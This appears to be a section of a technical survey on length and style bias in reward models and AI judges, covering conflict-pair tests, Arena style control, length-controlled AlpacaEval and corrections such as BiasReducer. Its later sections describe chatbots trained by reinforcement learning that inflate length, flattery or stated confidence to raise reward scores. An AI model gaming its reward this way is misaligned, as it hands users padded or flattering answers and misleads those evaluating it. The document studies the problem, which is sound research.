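| Better text is longer | 640 | 544 (85%) | 640 (100%) |
| Better text is shorter | 360 | 162 (45%) | 0 (0%) |
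| All | 1,000 | 706 (70.6%) | 640 (64%) |

The model beats the baseline by 6.6 points overall, but on the 360 conflict pairs, where length points to the wrong answer, it gets only 162 right, fewer than the 180 expected from guessing. Guessing would produce a score that low only about 3% of the time, so this is probably not bad luck.

The model does respond to quality. It chooses the longer text in 85% of pairs when that text is better and in 55% when it is worse, while a pure length rule would choose it every time. The logistic formula used for pairs of forum posts can separate the two influences. Let q be the advantage that the better text gets for its content and b the bonus that the longer text gets for its length. Then

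q + b = ln(.85 / .15) = 1.73 when the better text is longer, and

q − b = ln(.45 / .55) = −.20 when it is shorter,

which gives q = .77 and b = .97. Length counts for more than content in this model. Without the bonus, it would be right on about 68% of both kinds of pair, assuming that the texts differ equally in content in both. The bonus therefore adds about 2 points to its overall accuracy and costs 23 points on the conflict pairs. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would choose the model with the bonus.

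Wrong labels can also lower a model's accuracy on conflict pairs. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong at random, as might happen with votes. The longer text is then truly better in 675 of the 1,000 pairs, and the errors turn 67.5 of these into apparent conflict pairs. About 19% of the conflict pairs have the wrong label, compared with 5% of the others. A perfect judge of quality would agree with 95% of the labels when the longer text won, but only 81% when the shorter text won. A gap of 14 points could therefore arise without any reliance on length, but random errors at this rate can't explain accuracy below 50% on conflict pairs.

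### Test sets built from conflict pairs

Conflict pairs in ordinary data may also be harder for other reasons, such as their subjects. *RM-Bench* (2024) avoids this problem by testing reward models on the same content in different styles, across chat, programming, mathematics and safety. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how a language model rewrote each detailed, formatted answer in two plainer styles. Each preferred answer and each rejected one therefore has three versions, giving nine comparisons per question.

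| Preferred answer | Rejected answer: short | Rejected answer: detailed | Rejected answer: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

RM-Bench-Hard is the average over the three Hard cells, where style favours the wrong answer. The Normal cells are also useful because both answers have the same style, so a model can't succeed there by preferring length or formatting.

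In 2024, even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat chance when style was misleading. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives results for three models.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX, 7 billion | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
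| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% |

All three models can tell good answers from bad ones when the style is the same, but not when the bad answer looks better. The largest model is the most accurate in every column, but its accuracy is still 40 points lower on Hard than on Easy.

The same researchers split RewardBench, a more ordinary test set, by whether the preferred answer was longer. FsfairX was right on 95.1% of the pairs where it was longer and 77.9% of the rest. GRM was right on 89.9% and 89.3%, but its 45.7% on RM-Bench-Hard suggests that it has a problem with length that this split didn't reveal. This is probably because answers in ordinary pairs often differ so much in quality that a bonus for style rarely changes the result. RM-Bench also varies formatting, which a split by length doesn't isolate.

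In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a conflict set from real votes without rewriting any answers. They started with 140,000 human comparisons from Arena, a site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. They kept English, single-question, non-programming pairs with a clear winner, where the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much formatting. Arena-StyleConflict is a sample of 1,000 of these pairs. The 1.3 rule does not apply to RM-Bench-Hard.

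Five reward models averaged 52.5% on RM-Bench-Hard and 32.8% on Arena-StyleConflict. Accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard varied widely by subject, from 26% in chat to 85% in safety. The models also ranked differently on the two sets. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B had the highest score on RM-Bench-Hard (60.0%) but the second lowest on Arena-StyleConflict (22.9%). Even an ideal judge would score below 100% on Arena-StyleConflict, because some Arena votes are surely careless and selecting only conflict pairs raises their share. But careless votes can't easily explain an accuracy of 22.9%.

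A high score on a conflict set doesn't prove that a model is sound. A rule that always picks the shorter answer would score 100% on Arena-StyleConflict. Shinoda and colleagues report a less extreme case, in which one length correction raised FsfairX's accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered it on the Easy pairs from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the corrected model seems about as biased towards plain answers as the original was towards elaborate ones. Developers should therefore always report results on conflict pairs together with results on pairs where the longer answer is better.

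### Comparisons within and between groups

Another way to separate length from quality is to find texts whose lengths differ for reasons unrelated to quality, such as the habits of different writers. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) did this with 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered every question at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six combinations of model and effort level then graded the answers, using the official answers and marking criteria where these existed.

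The graders may not have favored length itself, even though longer answers to the same question tended to score higher. Within a question, the typical rank correlation between length and score was between .60 and .74 for each of the six graders. But Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters, 2.3 times as long as Luna's, and the two models' average scores were almost equal, at .875 and .868 of full marks. At high effort, Luna's answers averaged 234 characters and scored .055 higher than Sonnet's, which averaged 538.

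An invented example shows how both findings can be true. A terse writer uses 50 words for each point and a wordy one uses 115. The grader gives one mark per point and ignores length.

| Points covered | Terse writer | Wordy writer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 words | 230 words | 2 |
| 3 | 150 words | 345 words | 3 |
| 4 | 200 words | 460 words | 4 |

Each writer's longer answers get higher marks because they cover more points, and the rank correlation between length and marks across all six answers is .48. But both writers average 3 marks, and one writes 2.3 times as much as the other. Length tracks coverage within each writer's answers but not between writers, because one uses more words to make the same points. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and Lin gives essentially the same explanation.

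The correlations in the study are higher than .48, possibly in part because Lin included a blank answer sheet as a check on the graders. Lin doesn't state whether the within-question correlations include this sheet. Adding a blank answer with zero words and zero marks to the example raises the correlation from .48 to .68, which is within the range Lin reports.

The comparison between writers is better evidence, but it depends on only two models and 24 questions. Nobody marked the answers by hand, so Sonnet's answers could have been slightly worse than Luna's and gained a little from their length. Most scores were also near the top of the scale, so a bonus for length would be hard to detect. The study still makes a large reward for length unlikely when graders have an official answer to check against, but graders could behave differently without one.

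The choice of groups determines what such a comparison controls for. For example, Tong and colleagues matched papers by author or topic, but the matched papers could still differ in length.

### Edits that keep the content

The most direct test, which Walsh and Ivan used for padding, is to change the length or formatting of a text and score it again. If nothing else has changed, the edit caused any difference in the score. A program can delete the symbols that mark headings and bold text without altering a word. Length is harder to change by itself, and repeating a paragraph tests only the most obvious kind of padding. Most researchers therefore ask a language model to rewrite the text, but the rewrite usually changes other things too.

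In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) use film reviews to show that rewriting a text to change one feature can change others too. They asked GPT-4o to change whether a review started with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. One review that started with a vowel was full of typing errors and scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the first word but also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Someone who simply compared the two scores would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

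They solve this with a double rewrite, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. A language model rewrites the text to change the feature, then rewrites its own version to restore the original feature. The estimated effect is the difference in score between the two rewrites.

The second rewrite of the film review started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of starting with a vowel is 0. Both rewrites have corrected spelling, so the effect of the correction cancels out. In an experiment where only the reviews that started with a vowel had typing errors, the simpler estimates became less accurate as the number of errors grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

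The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and affect the score additively. This is plausible for spelling but doubtful for length. A rewriter that shortens an answer leaves out details, and it must restore or invent some when it lengthens the result. The two rewrites then differ in content as well as length, so the estimate may include a legitimate reward for detail.

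Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models of the time, including FsfairX. They found that length affected scores much less than a simple comparison of long and short answers would suggest, and they argue that much of the apparent length bias may come from such comparisons. This is consistent with the results from conflict pairs, because an effect that is small compared with the usual spread of scores can still decide which of two similar answers scores higher.

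Human checks help, but they can't guarantee that an edit changed only the intended feature. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) had a language model worsen English test responses on one criterion at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary, while keeping the length within 10% of the original. Two trained raters each compared 104 worsened responses with the originals and named the right criterion every time. The researchers point out that this shows the intended change was recognisable but doesn't rule out other changes. For instance, a spelling mistake can look like a grammatical one.

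The padding test should be paired with edits that lower a text's quality, because a model that gives every text the same score will pass any test in which the score should stay constant. A useful scorer should hardly react to padding but should give a lower score when someone inserts a false claim or removes a step of the argument without changing the length.

### Features inside the model

Researchers can also look for a proxy feature in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues, 2026) did this for computer science papers. The researchers had two versions of Gemma 2, a Google language model, write a three-sentence summary of each paper. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, to find which features were active.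 Many of these features each correspond to one recognisable topic or style. The researchers trained decision trees on these features to separate papers in the top quarter for citations from those in the bottom quarter.

The trees were right on 65% to 72% of papers, compared with 50% for guessing. The most important features included signs of a literature review, details of research methods, and names of popular technologies such as big data and cloud computing. One of the fifteen main features was hard to interpret but probably related to the length of the text. The researchers had asked for three-sentence summaries to prevent length from distorting the results, but three-sentence summaries can still vary in length.

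The labels were citations and measures of journal prestige, although the paper's title refers to scientific quality. The decision trees learned from those labels, so they show what information the activations contain, not what Gemma would use if someone asked it to judge a paper.

Huang and colleagues show how large that difference can be in a study of 25 language models and 75 responses with human scores. For the longest writing task, a regression on the activations in each model's best layer explained 77% of the variation in human scores, on average. This figure is imprecise because the task had only 30 responses. Across all tasks, the models' own scores had a median correlation of only .41 with the human scores. The activations evidently contained information about quality that was mostly missing from the models' own scores. The regression also needs a length-only baseline, because it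 may be using the activations to predict scores from response length.

To test what a model uses, researchers have to change its activations and see whether the score changes. Huang and colleagues found a direction in the activations for each marking criterion and added it while the model scored a response that had been made worse on one criterion. Adding the direction for that criterion raised the score by only 0.0074 points more than adding a different one, which is under 2% of the whole effect. The direction for spelling and punctuation had the strongest general effect, stronger than a direction learned from the human scores. This suggests that the models' scores depend more on surface features than on the information about quality in their activations. However, the models were not trained to follow instructions, and each direction came from at most 12 pairs of essays.

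Shinoda and colleagues found the neurons in two reward models whose activations correlated most strongly with length, bold text and three other surface features. Most were in the early layers. When the researchers fixed these neurons at their median values, FsfairX's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 77.9% to 78.0% for pairs in which the preferred answer was shorter, and from 95.1% to 95.3% for the others, so the gap stayed at about 17 points. The neurons may track length without causing the model to reward it, or other neurons may contain the same information. Fein and colleagues' result is stronger evidence of reliance on length, because removing a single direction reduced the effect of length on the scores.

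### When the evidence is enough

Showing that a model measures more than length takes less evidence than showing that it doesn't rely on length. For the first claim, adding the model's scores to a regression that already includes length should improve predictions on new texts, and the model should pick the better of two equally long texts well over half the time. The invented model with 70.6% accuracy could meet both conditions and give length more weight than content. GRM is right on 71.5% of pairs in the same style, so it measures more than style, but it clearly relies on style too.

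The claim that a model doesn't rely on length needs three further results:

- The model is about as accurate on conflict pairs as on other pairs, after an allowance for wrong labels.
- Padding a text hardly changes its score, whether the text is good or bad.
- Damaging the content without changing the length lowers the score.

All of these tests should be run on the same model, with the kind of text it will be used on. If a model passes the padding test but does badly on conflict pairs, it may be using something that usually accompanies length, such as technical vocabulary. Inspecting its activations can help find the cause, but finding information about quality in them doesn't make a model reliable if it fails the other tests.

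Passing these tests for length rules out reliance on length, but not on other proxy features. A citation judge could pass all of them and still choose papers by how fashionable their topics are, so a developer has to repeat the tests for each proxy feature that could plausibly affect the labels.

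## Removing a proxy feature, and what it costs

A developer who finds that a model relies on length can correct the training data, the trained model, or the statistics that turn its outputs into a ranking. Any of these corrections can also remove information about quality, because better texts tend to be longer.

The earlier grading example gives an idea of what is lost by removing a feature. The content signal correlates .50 with quality and .20 with length, and length correlates .40 with quality. The trained model uses both the signal and length. The developer could instead use the signal alone, or she could make the scores uncorrelated with length by subtracting .20 × length from the signal. The last column shows how much each score changes, in its own standard deviations, when a student pads an essay by two standard deviations of length.

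| Score | Correlation with quality | Correlation with length | Effect of padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and length, as trained | .59 | .68 | +1.07 |
| Signal alone | .50 | .20 | 0 |
| Signal with its correlation with length removed | .43 | 0 | −0.41 |

The trained score is the most accurate for ordinary essays but the easiest to inflate with padding. The signal alone is less accurate, but padding doesn't affect it. Forcing the correlation with length to zero reduces accuracy further and overcorrects, so that padding lowers the score even though the quality is the same. Overcorrection would make even a perfect measure of quality less accurate, lowering its correlation with quality from 1 to √(1 − .40²), or about .92.

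### Changing the training data

The simplest correction is to balance the data so that the longer text wins half the time. According to *Patterning in Practice*, the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of the comparisons in open preference datasets. If it wins 640 pairs out of 1,000, the developer can discard 280 of those at random, or keep all 640 and give each a weight of 360/640, or about .56, in training.

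An even split overcorrects if length and quality are related. In the grading example, reducing the correlation between length and grade to zero gave length a negative weight. For length to have zero weight, that correlation should be .30 × .20 = .06, assuming the other two correlations stay the same. By the bell-curve formula, the longer essay would then get the higher grade in 52% of pairs, compared with 58% in the original data. In practice, a developer doesn't know these correlations, so she has to try several degrees of balancing and test each one on conflict pairs and on pairs where the longer text is better.

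Another method is to add counterexamples. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a feature such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add it. In each new pair, the answer with the feature loses. They mixed these pairs with ordinary comparisons from Arena and trained their reward models further on the mixture. The table gives the change in how often the models disagreed with the human majority.

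| Feature | Change in disagreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their accuracy on RewardBench, a general test, hardly changed. The counterexamples helped most where the models had chosen answers with a feature much more often than people did. But the models had already chosen structured answers about as often as people, and flattering answers less often. Training on pairs in which these features always lose made the models choose answers with them too rarely. Adding the feature to the winning answer in some pairs might prevent this overcorrection. The human judgments cover only 100 pairs per feature, so the three smaller changes, including the one for length, could be due to chance.

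### Reweighting individual pairs

*Patterning in Practice* takes the idea of weighting further and calculates a separate weight for every training pair. The researchers first trained a nine-billion-parameter reward model on 74,508 pairs in the usual way. They then took these steps:

1. They sampled many slightly altered versions of the model that still fitted the training data well.
2. They recorded each version's error on the training pairs and on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench, which tests the same answers in different styles.
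3. They estimated how extra weight on each pair would change the error on each part:

   influence = −Cov(error on that part, error on the pair − average training error).

If the versions with a low error on a pair also tend to have a low error on Hard, more weight on that pair should reduce the Hard error. Their main target was to raise the Easy error, lower the Hard error by the same amount, and lower the Normal error by half as much. They calculated the smallest change in the weights that should reach the target, then trained a new model with the new weights. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for these pairs they swapped the winner and the loser.

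A second version set separate targets for five subjects, such as chat and programming.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, one target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, separate targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With one target, the model's accuracy rose 14 points on Hard pairs and fell 14 on Easy ones. Some of the loss was deliberate, since the target included a higher error on Easy pairs. Accuracy on Hard pairs about chat rose from 29.9% to 65.9%, but it hardly changed on those about programming.

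Accuracy fell most on safety questions that a chatbot should answer. The correct choice there is a full reply, and the wrong one is a refusal, which is usually much shorter. On the Easy pairs of these questions, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. A correction against length can therefore greatly reduce accuracy where readers want the longer answer. The researchers traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which a short refusal had lost, and used that finding to design the separate targets.

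These results probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to test the new model. On RewardBench 2, which has different questions, accuracy fell in both versions. The method still did far better than reweighting by length alone, which left the model more accurate on Hard pairs than on Easy ones and lowered its RewardBench 2 score much more. The weights also worked for smaller and larger models of the same family without recalculation, so they seem to reflect the data and not just one model.

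### Correcting a ranking

Someone who only wants to rank chatbots can leave the judge alone and correct the statistics. AlpacaEval, an automatic test from 2023, has GPT-4 Turbo compare a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The chatbot's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if the two models' answers were equally long. They fit the formula

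P(chatbot beats baseline) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d) + ψ),

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). Here θ is the chatbot's overall advantage, d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation, φ is the effect of length, and ψ adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. After fitting the formula, they set the length term to zero and average the probabilities over all the instructions.

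Suppose θ is −.40, φ is 1 and ψ is 0, and the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is .76, the chatbot wins with probability logistic(−.40 + .76), or 59%. Without the length term, the probability falls to logistic(−.40), or 40%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling the baseline model to be concise or detailed. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction, and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because concise answers can leave out useful information. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Arena's human ranking from .94 to .98 across 38 models, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = .07).

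A developer could try to exploit the correction by shortening her chatbot's answers to questions it handles badly. The formula would then attribute the losses to length and remove them from the score. To counter this, Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the formula attributes poor results to the chatbot first.

The estimate also requires some long and some short answers from each chatbot. If a chatbot's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, the data reveal little about how it would do at equal length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and suggests that the estimate may be bad for one model whose training had lengthened its answers by an average of 1,883 characters. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers moved one model's length-controlled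 win rate between 23% and 29% just by asking for different lengths. Some of that change could reflect real differences in quality.

### Style control on Arena

Arena ranks chatbots by visitors' votes, using the same logistic formula. In 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for length and for the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists:

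P(A beats B) = logistic(β of A − β of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Each β is a chatbot's strength, each z measures how much the two answers differ on one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. For length,

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

On this measure, 40 words against 20 is a large difference (.33) and 520 against 500 is a tiny one (.02). Ranking the chatbots by β alone is the same as setting all the style terms to zero.

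Suppose A usually writes 600 words and B writes 200, so z is .5. If γ for length is .8, an invented value, length adds .4 to A's log-odds of winning. A would then win 60% of the votes when the two are equally strong, so a 60% win rate would leave them tied in the corrected ranking.

Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose considerably.

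The estimate of γ comes mainly from differences between questions. If A does better against B on questions where its answer is unusually long, γ goes up. But A may write more on those questions because it has more relevant knowledge, in which case γ includes some of the effect of quality and the correction removes it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using the example of a reasoning question, where a written-out explanation can make an answer both longer and better. They planned randomized trials to measure the effect of length directly.

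Arena still uses style control, but not on every leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary formula by default in August 2025 because style affected search votes differently. This implies that at least some other leaderboards used style control by default. The style-controlled text ranking was still active in 2026, when *Text style control is out of sync*, by andreferretti, reported a missing model and a maintainer updated the data.

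In May 2026 Arena added two more terms to the formula for its text, vision, search and document rankings. It had started turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, and votes in those comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Loading time is safer to control for than length, because it doesn't affect how well an answer is written.

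### Editing a trained model

Correcting a ranking doesn't help someone who needs a score for each answer. Some methods change these scores without retraining the model. The simplest is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score for every character in the answer.

Shinoda and colleagues identified the neurons that track length and other surface features and fixed each one at its median value, so that it no longer varied with the answer. They changed less than 2% of each model's neurons.

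The table compares this with two length corrections for FsfairX. The local regression estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the estimate.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Local regression on length | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixed neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

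Fixing the neurons avoided any loss on Easy pairs, but it didn't help on Hard ones. On a second model, it raised Hard accuracy by only 1.9 points. The plain length penalty had the best overall accuracy for both models. The lack of a trade-off, which Shinoda and colleagues present as the main advantage of their method, is unsurprising given how little the correction changes.

BiasReducer, from Liu and colleagues, makes larger changes. It edits only the last step of a reward model, which computes the score by multiplying each number in an internal list h by the matching weight in a list w and adding up the results.

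First, BiasReducer trains a small network to detect named features, such as length and confidence, in the internal numbers. The training uses natural differences between answers, along with rewrites that deliberately change one feature. Next, it finds the direction C in which the internal numbers tend to move when a feature increases, and reduces the part of w that points that way:

new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C.

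If w is (3, 4) and C is (1, 0), then λ = 1 changes w to (0, 4), and λ = ½ changes it to (1.5, 4). For each feature, BiasReducer uses the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary pairs by more than a set amount.

Finally, it selects the edits for a new dataset. It ranks the features twice, by how strongly the original scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then adds the two ranks and applies the edits for the top features. This step requires the answers and their scores, but no human preferences.

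Across five reward models, BiasReducer raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench-Hard and from 32.8% to about 51% on Arena-StyleConflict. Retraining on specially constructed data gained only 4 to 5 points on each test. Both tests contain only conflict pairs, so part of BiasReducer's gain could come from the models now penalising style. The limit on lost accuracy partly protects against this.

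### Bias substitution

Suppressing one proxy feature can make another more influential. Suppose word count and the number of headings each correlate .24 with the grade and .50 with each other. A regression on both gives each a weight of

(.24 − .24 × .50) / (1 − .50²) = .16.

If the developer deletes word count and retrains, the weight on headings rises to .24, because headings now provide some of the information that word count used to provide.

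*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem that can arise without retraining the reward model. A chatbot trained on corrected scores can no longer raise them by writing more, so it may learn to raise them in other ways. This can happen only if several proxy features correlate with one another and each is partly informative about quality. The paper reports one such correlation in 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a penalty on length could favour flattery.

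In one test, researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model and a length penalty. The strongest penalty shortened its average answer from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). Accuracy stayed the same on multiple-choice questions but fell from 56% to 41% on open-answer trivia questions. The model's stated confidence rose from .80 to .84 and became a worse guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty had none of these effects.

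The penalty therefore did harm, at least for this small model. It is less certain that confidence replaced length. Confidence rose only slightly while accuracy fell a lot, and part of the fall may have come from the shorter answers themselves. That part would be overcorrection, which Lamparth and colleagues distinguish from substitution as follows:

| Effect on the trained chatbot | Other proxy features stay the same | Another proxy feature changes |
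|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

They prove that no result on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish these four outcomes, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer. Their proof constructs four cases with the same test data, reward model and correction. The cases differ only in the starting chatbot, and each ends in a different cell of the table. The chatbot's new answers can differ from the test answers, so the developer has to examine both. None of the 30 published studies of corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough evidence to establish a clean success.

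An average can also hide overcorrection. Applying the local regression on length to five reward models reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from .316 to .037 across a set of questions. But among answers to the same question, four of the models now tended to give longer answers lower scores, and for three of these the new correlation was stronger than the original. Using these four models' scores to pick the best of several answers to one question would bias the choice towards short ones.

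### Which correction to use

For a public ranking, the statistical correction is usually best. It takes little computation, anyone with the votes can check it, and it leaves the original data intact. The corrected and uncorrected rankings should appear side by side, because the correction may remove some credit for real quality, while the uncorrected ranking may reward padding.

For predicting grades, votes or citations, it is often best not to correct for length, at least until authors start padding their texts. The developer should then make the model less sensitive to length itself, as in the second row of the grading table, and accept a small loss of accuracy. She shouldn't try to remove the whole correlation between length and the model's predictions.

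If the scores will be used to train another model, they need to be corrected individually, through the data or the reward model. A mild correction is safer, because training can exploit an overcorrection just as it exploits the original bias. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running a short trial with at least two different starting models and measuring the length, confidence and flattery of their answers as well as correctness.

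Which correction looks better also depends on the test. Shinoda and colleagues trained a Llama model on preferences from FsfairX and measured its AlpacaEval win rates. With the length penalty, its length-controlled win rate was 44.0% and its ordinary win rate was 46.9%. With the fixed neurons, they were 39.5% and 51.2%. A developer should therefore decide how long her readers want responses to be before she compares corrections.

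## What happens when the score is used to train, select or decide

A score that predicts an outcome well on past texts can become less accurate once people act on it. The highest-scoring texts tend to be unusually high on the proxy feature, such as length, and writers who find out what raises the score change how they write. A language model trained to get high scores also changes how it writes, but faster and more thoroughly than people do.

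### Picking the highest scores

In the grading example, the trained model's scores correlate .59 with quality and .68 with length. Suppose a school gives a prize to the 1% of essays with the highest scores. If scores, quality and length all follow a bell curve, the winners' scores average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The winners are still good essays, with quality about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean (.59 × 2.67), but they are longer than they need to be, with length about 1.8 above. A perfect judge of quality would have chosen essays averaging 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in quality and only 1.1 above in length.

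Now suppose a tenth of the pupils, strong and weak alike, pad their essays by two standard deviations of length.

| | Nobody pads | A tenth of pupils pad |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores with quality, all essays | .59 | .56 |
| Padded essays among the top 1% | 0% | 60% |
| Average quality of the top 1%, in standard deviations | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The harm is concentrated among the winners, so a test on all the essays would barely detect the change. If every pupil padded by the same amount, the ranking would not change, and the only effect would be more reading for the teachers.

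Errors in a score cause this kind of trouble when they grow with something a writer can change. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the contrasting example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. That score still ranks texts perfectly, so picking the highest-scoring ones does no harm.

### Training against the score

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning, using a reward model's scores as the rewards. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from longer answers. They grouped answers by length in 20-token steps and compared scores before and after training within each group. They also trained the same starting models with a reward that depended only on length and was highest at a chosen target. Other language models then compared the trained models' answers with the starting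 models'.

| Source of the preferences | Average length in tokens, before and after | Share of the reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary training | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons (WebGPT) | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Votes on Stack Exchange | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Artificial comparisons (RLCD) | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On this evidence, training with the reward models taught the chatbots little more than training on word count could have. The 53% for Stack Exchange may make its reward model look better than it is, because the answers there were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

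Even if the language models that judged the answers favour length, that can't fully explain the win rates. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the WebGPT starting model, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The model trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so the training evidently changed something besides length. The researchers suggest that the penalty for straying too far from the starting model ruled out repetition, so the model had to reach the target length with fuller descriptions.

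The longer answer was labeled better in only 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of .72 with length among answers to the same question. Balancing the data by length had mixed results. With Stack Exchange votes, it produced a chatbot whose answers averaged 148 tokens and beat those from ordinary training 57% of the time. With the artificial comparisons, the chatbot trained on balanced data lost more often than it won.

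These were small models from 2023, but later ones can also grow wordy. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, describe how models exploit a reward model's preference for wordy answers, which can make their answers very much longer. Their correction shortened answers considerably, with results comparable to those of ordinary training. It multiplies the reward by

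1 / (1 + α × length / average length),

where α sets its strength and the average is over answers to the same question. A penalty that is subtracted from the reward can be reduced by writing a short, bad answer. Multiplication closes off this route, because an answer with a reward of zero still gets zero however short it is.

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, point out a remaining flaw in the multiplying correction. Training encourages answers that score above the average for their question and discourages the rest. When the researchers applied the correction to stored answers, it moved about 12% of them to the wrong side of that average. Their own method uses quality alone to decide which answers to encourage, then gives a bonus to the shorter ones among those.

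| Model | Instruction following | Hard chat questions | Creative writing | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 3,792 |
| Trained on quality scores | 26.9 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 4,207 |
| Trained with the bonus for short answers | 26.0 | 20.4 | 50.5 | 2,845 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash before training | 53.0 | 28.3 | 47.5 | 6,571 |
| Trained on quality scores | 40.1 | 60.2 | 80.6 | 7,199 |
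| Trained with the bonus for short answers | 39.0 | 59.3 | 81.8 | 4,904 |

Answers grew only about a tenth longer, and the models kept nearly all their gains in chat and writing with answers a third shorter, so the gains here did not come mainly from length. However, another language model judged the chat and writing. Training also damaged GLM's ability to follow instructions, and a check on length would not have revealed this, because its score fell by 13 points and did not recover when the answers got shorter.

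A reward can push length in either direction. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the uncorrected reward favoured short answers, and training on it cut their length by 35%. Training with the strongest correction tested increased length by 34%. The paper calls such a bias "harmless to read and unsafe to optimize against". Longer answers do not prove that the reward is faulty, however. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) traces some of the growth to the formula that the training program minimises, and shows that one model's answers grew longer on one mixture of training data and shorter on another.

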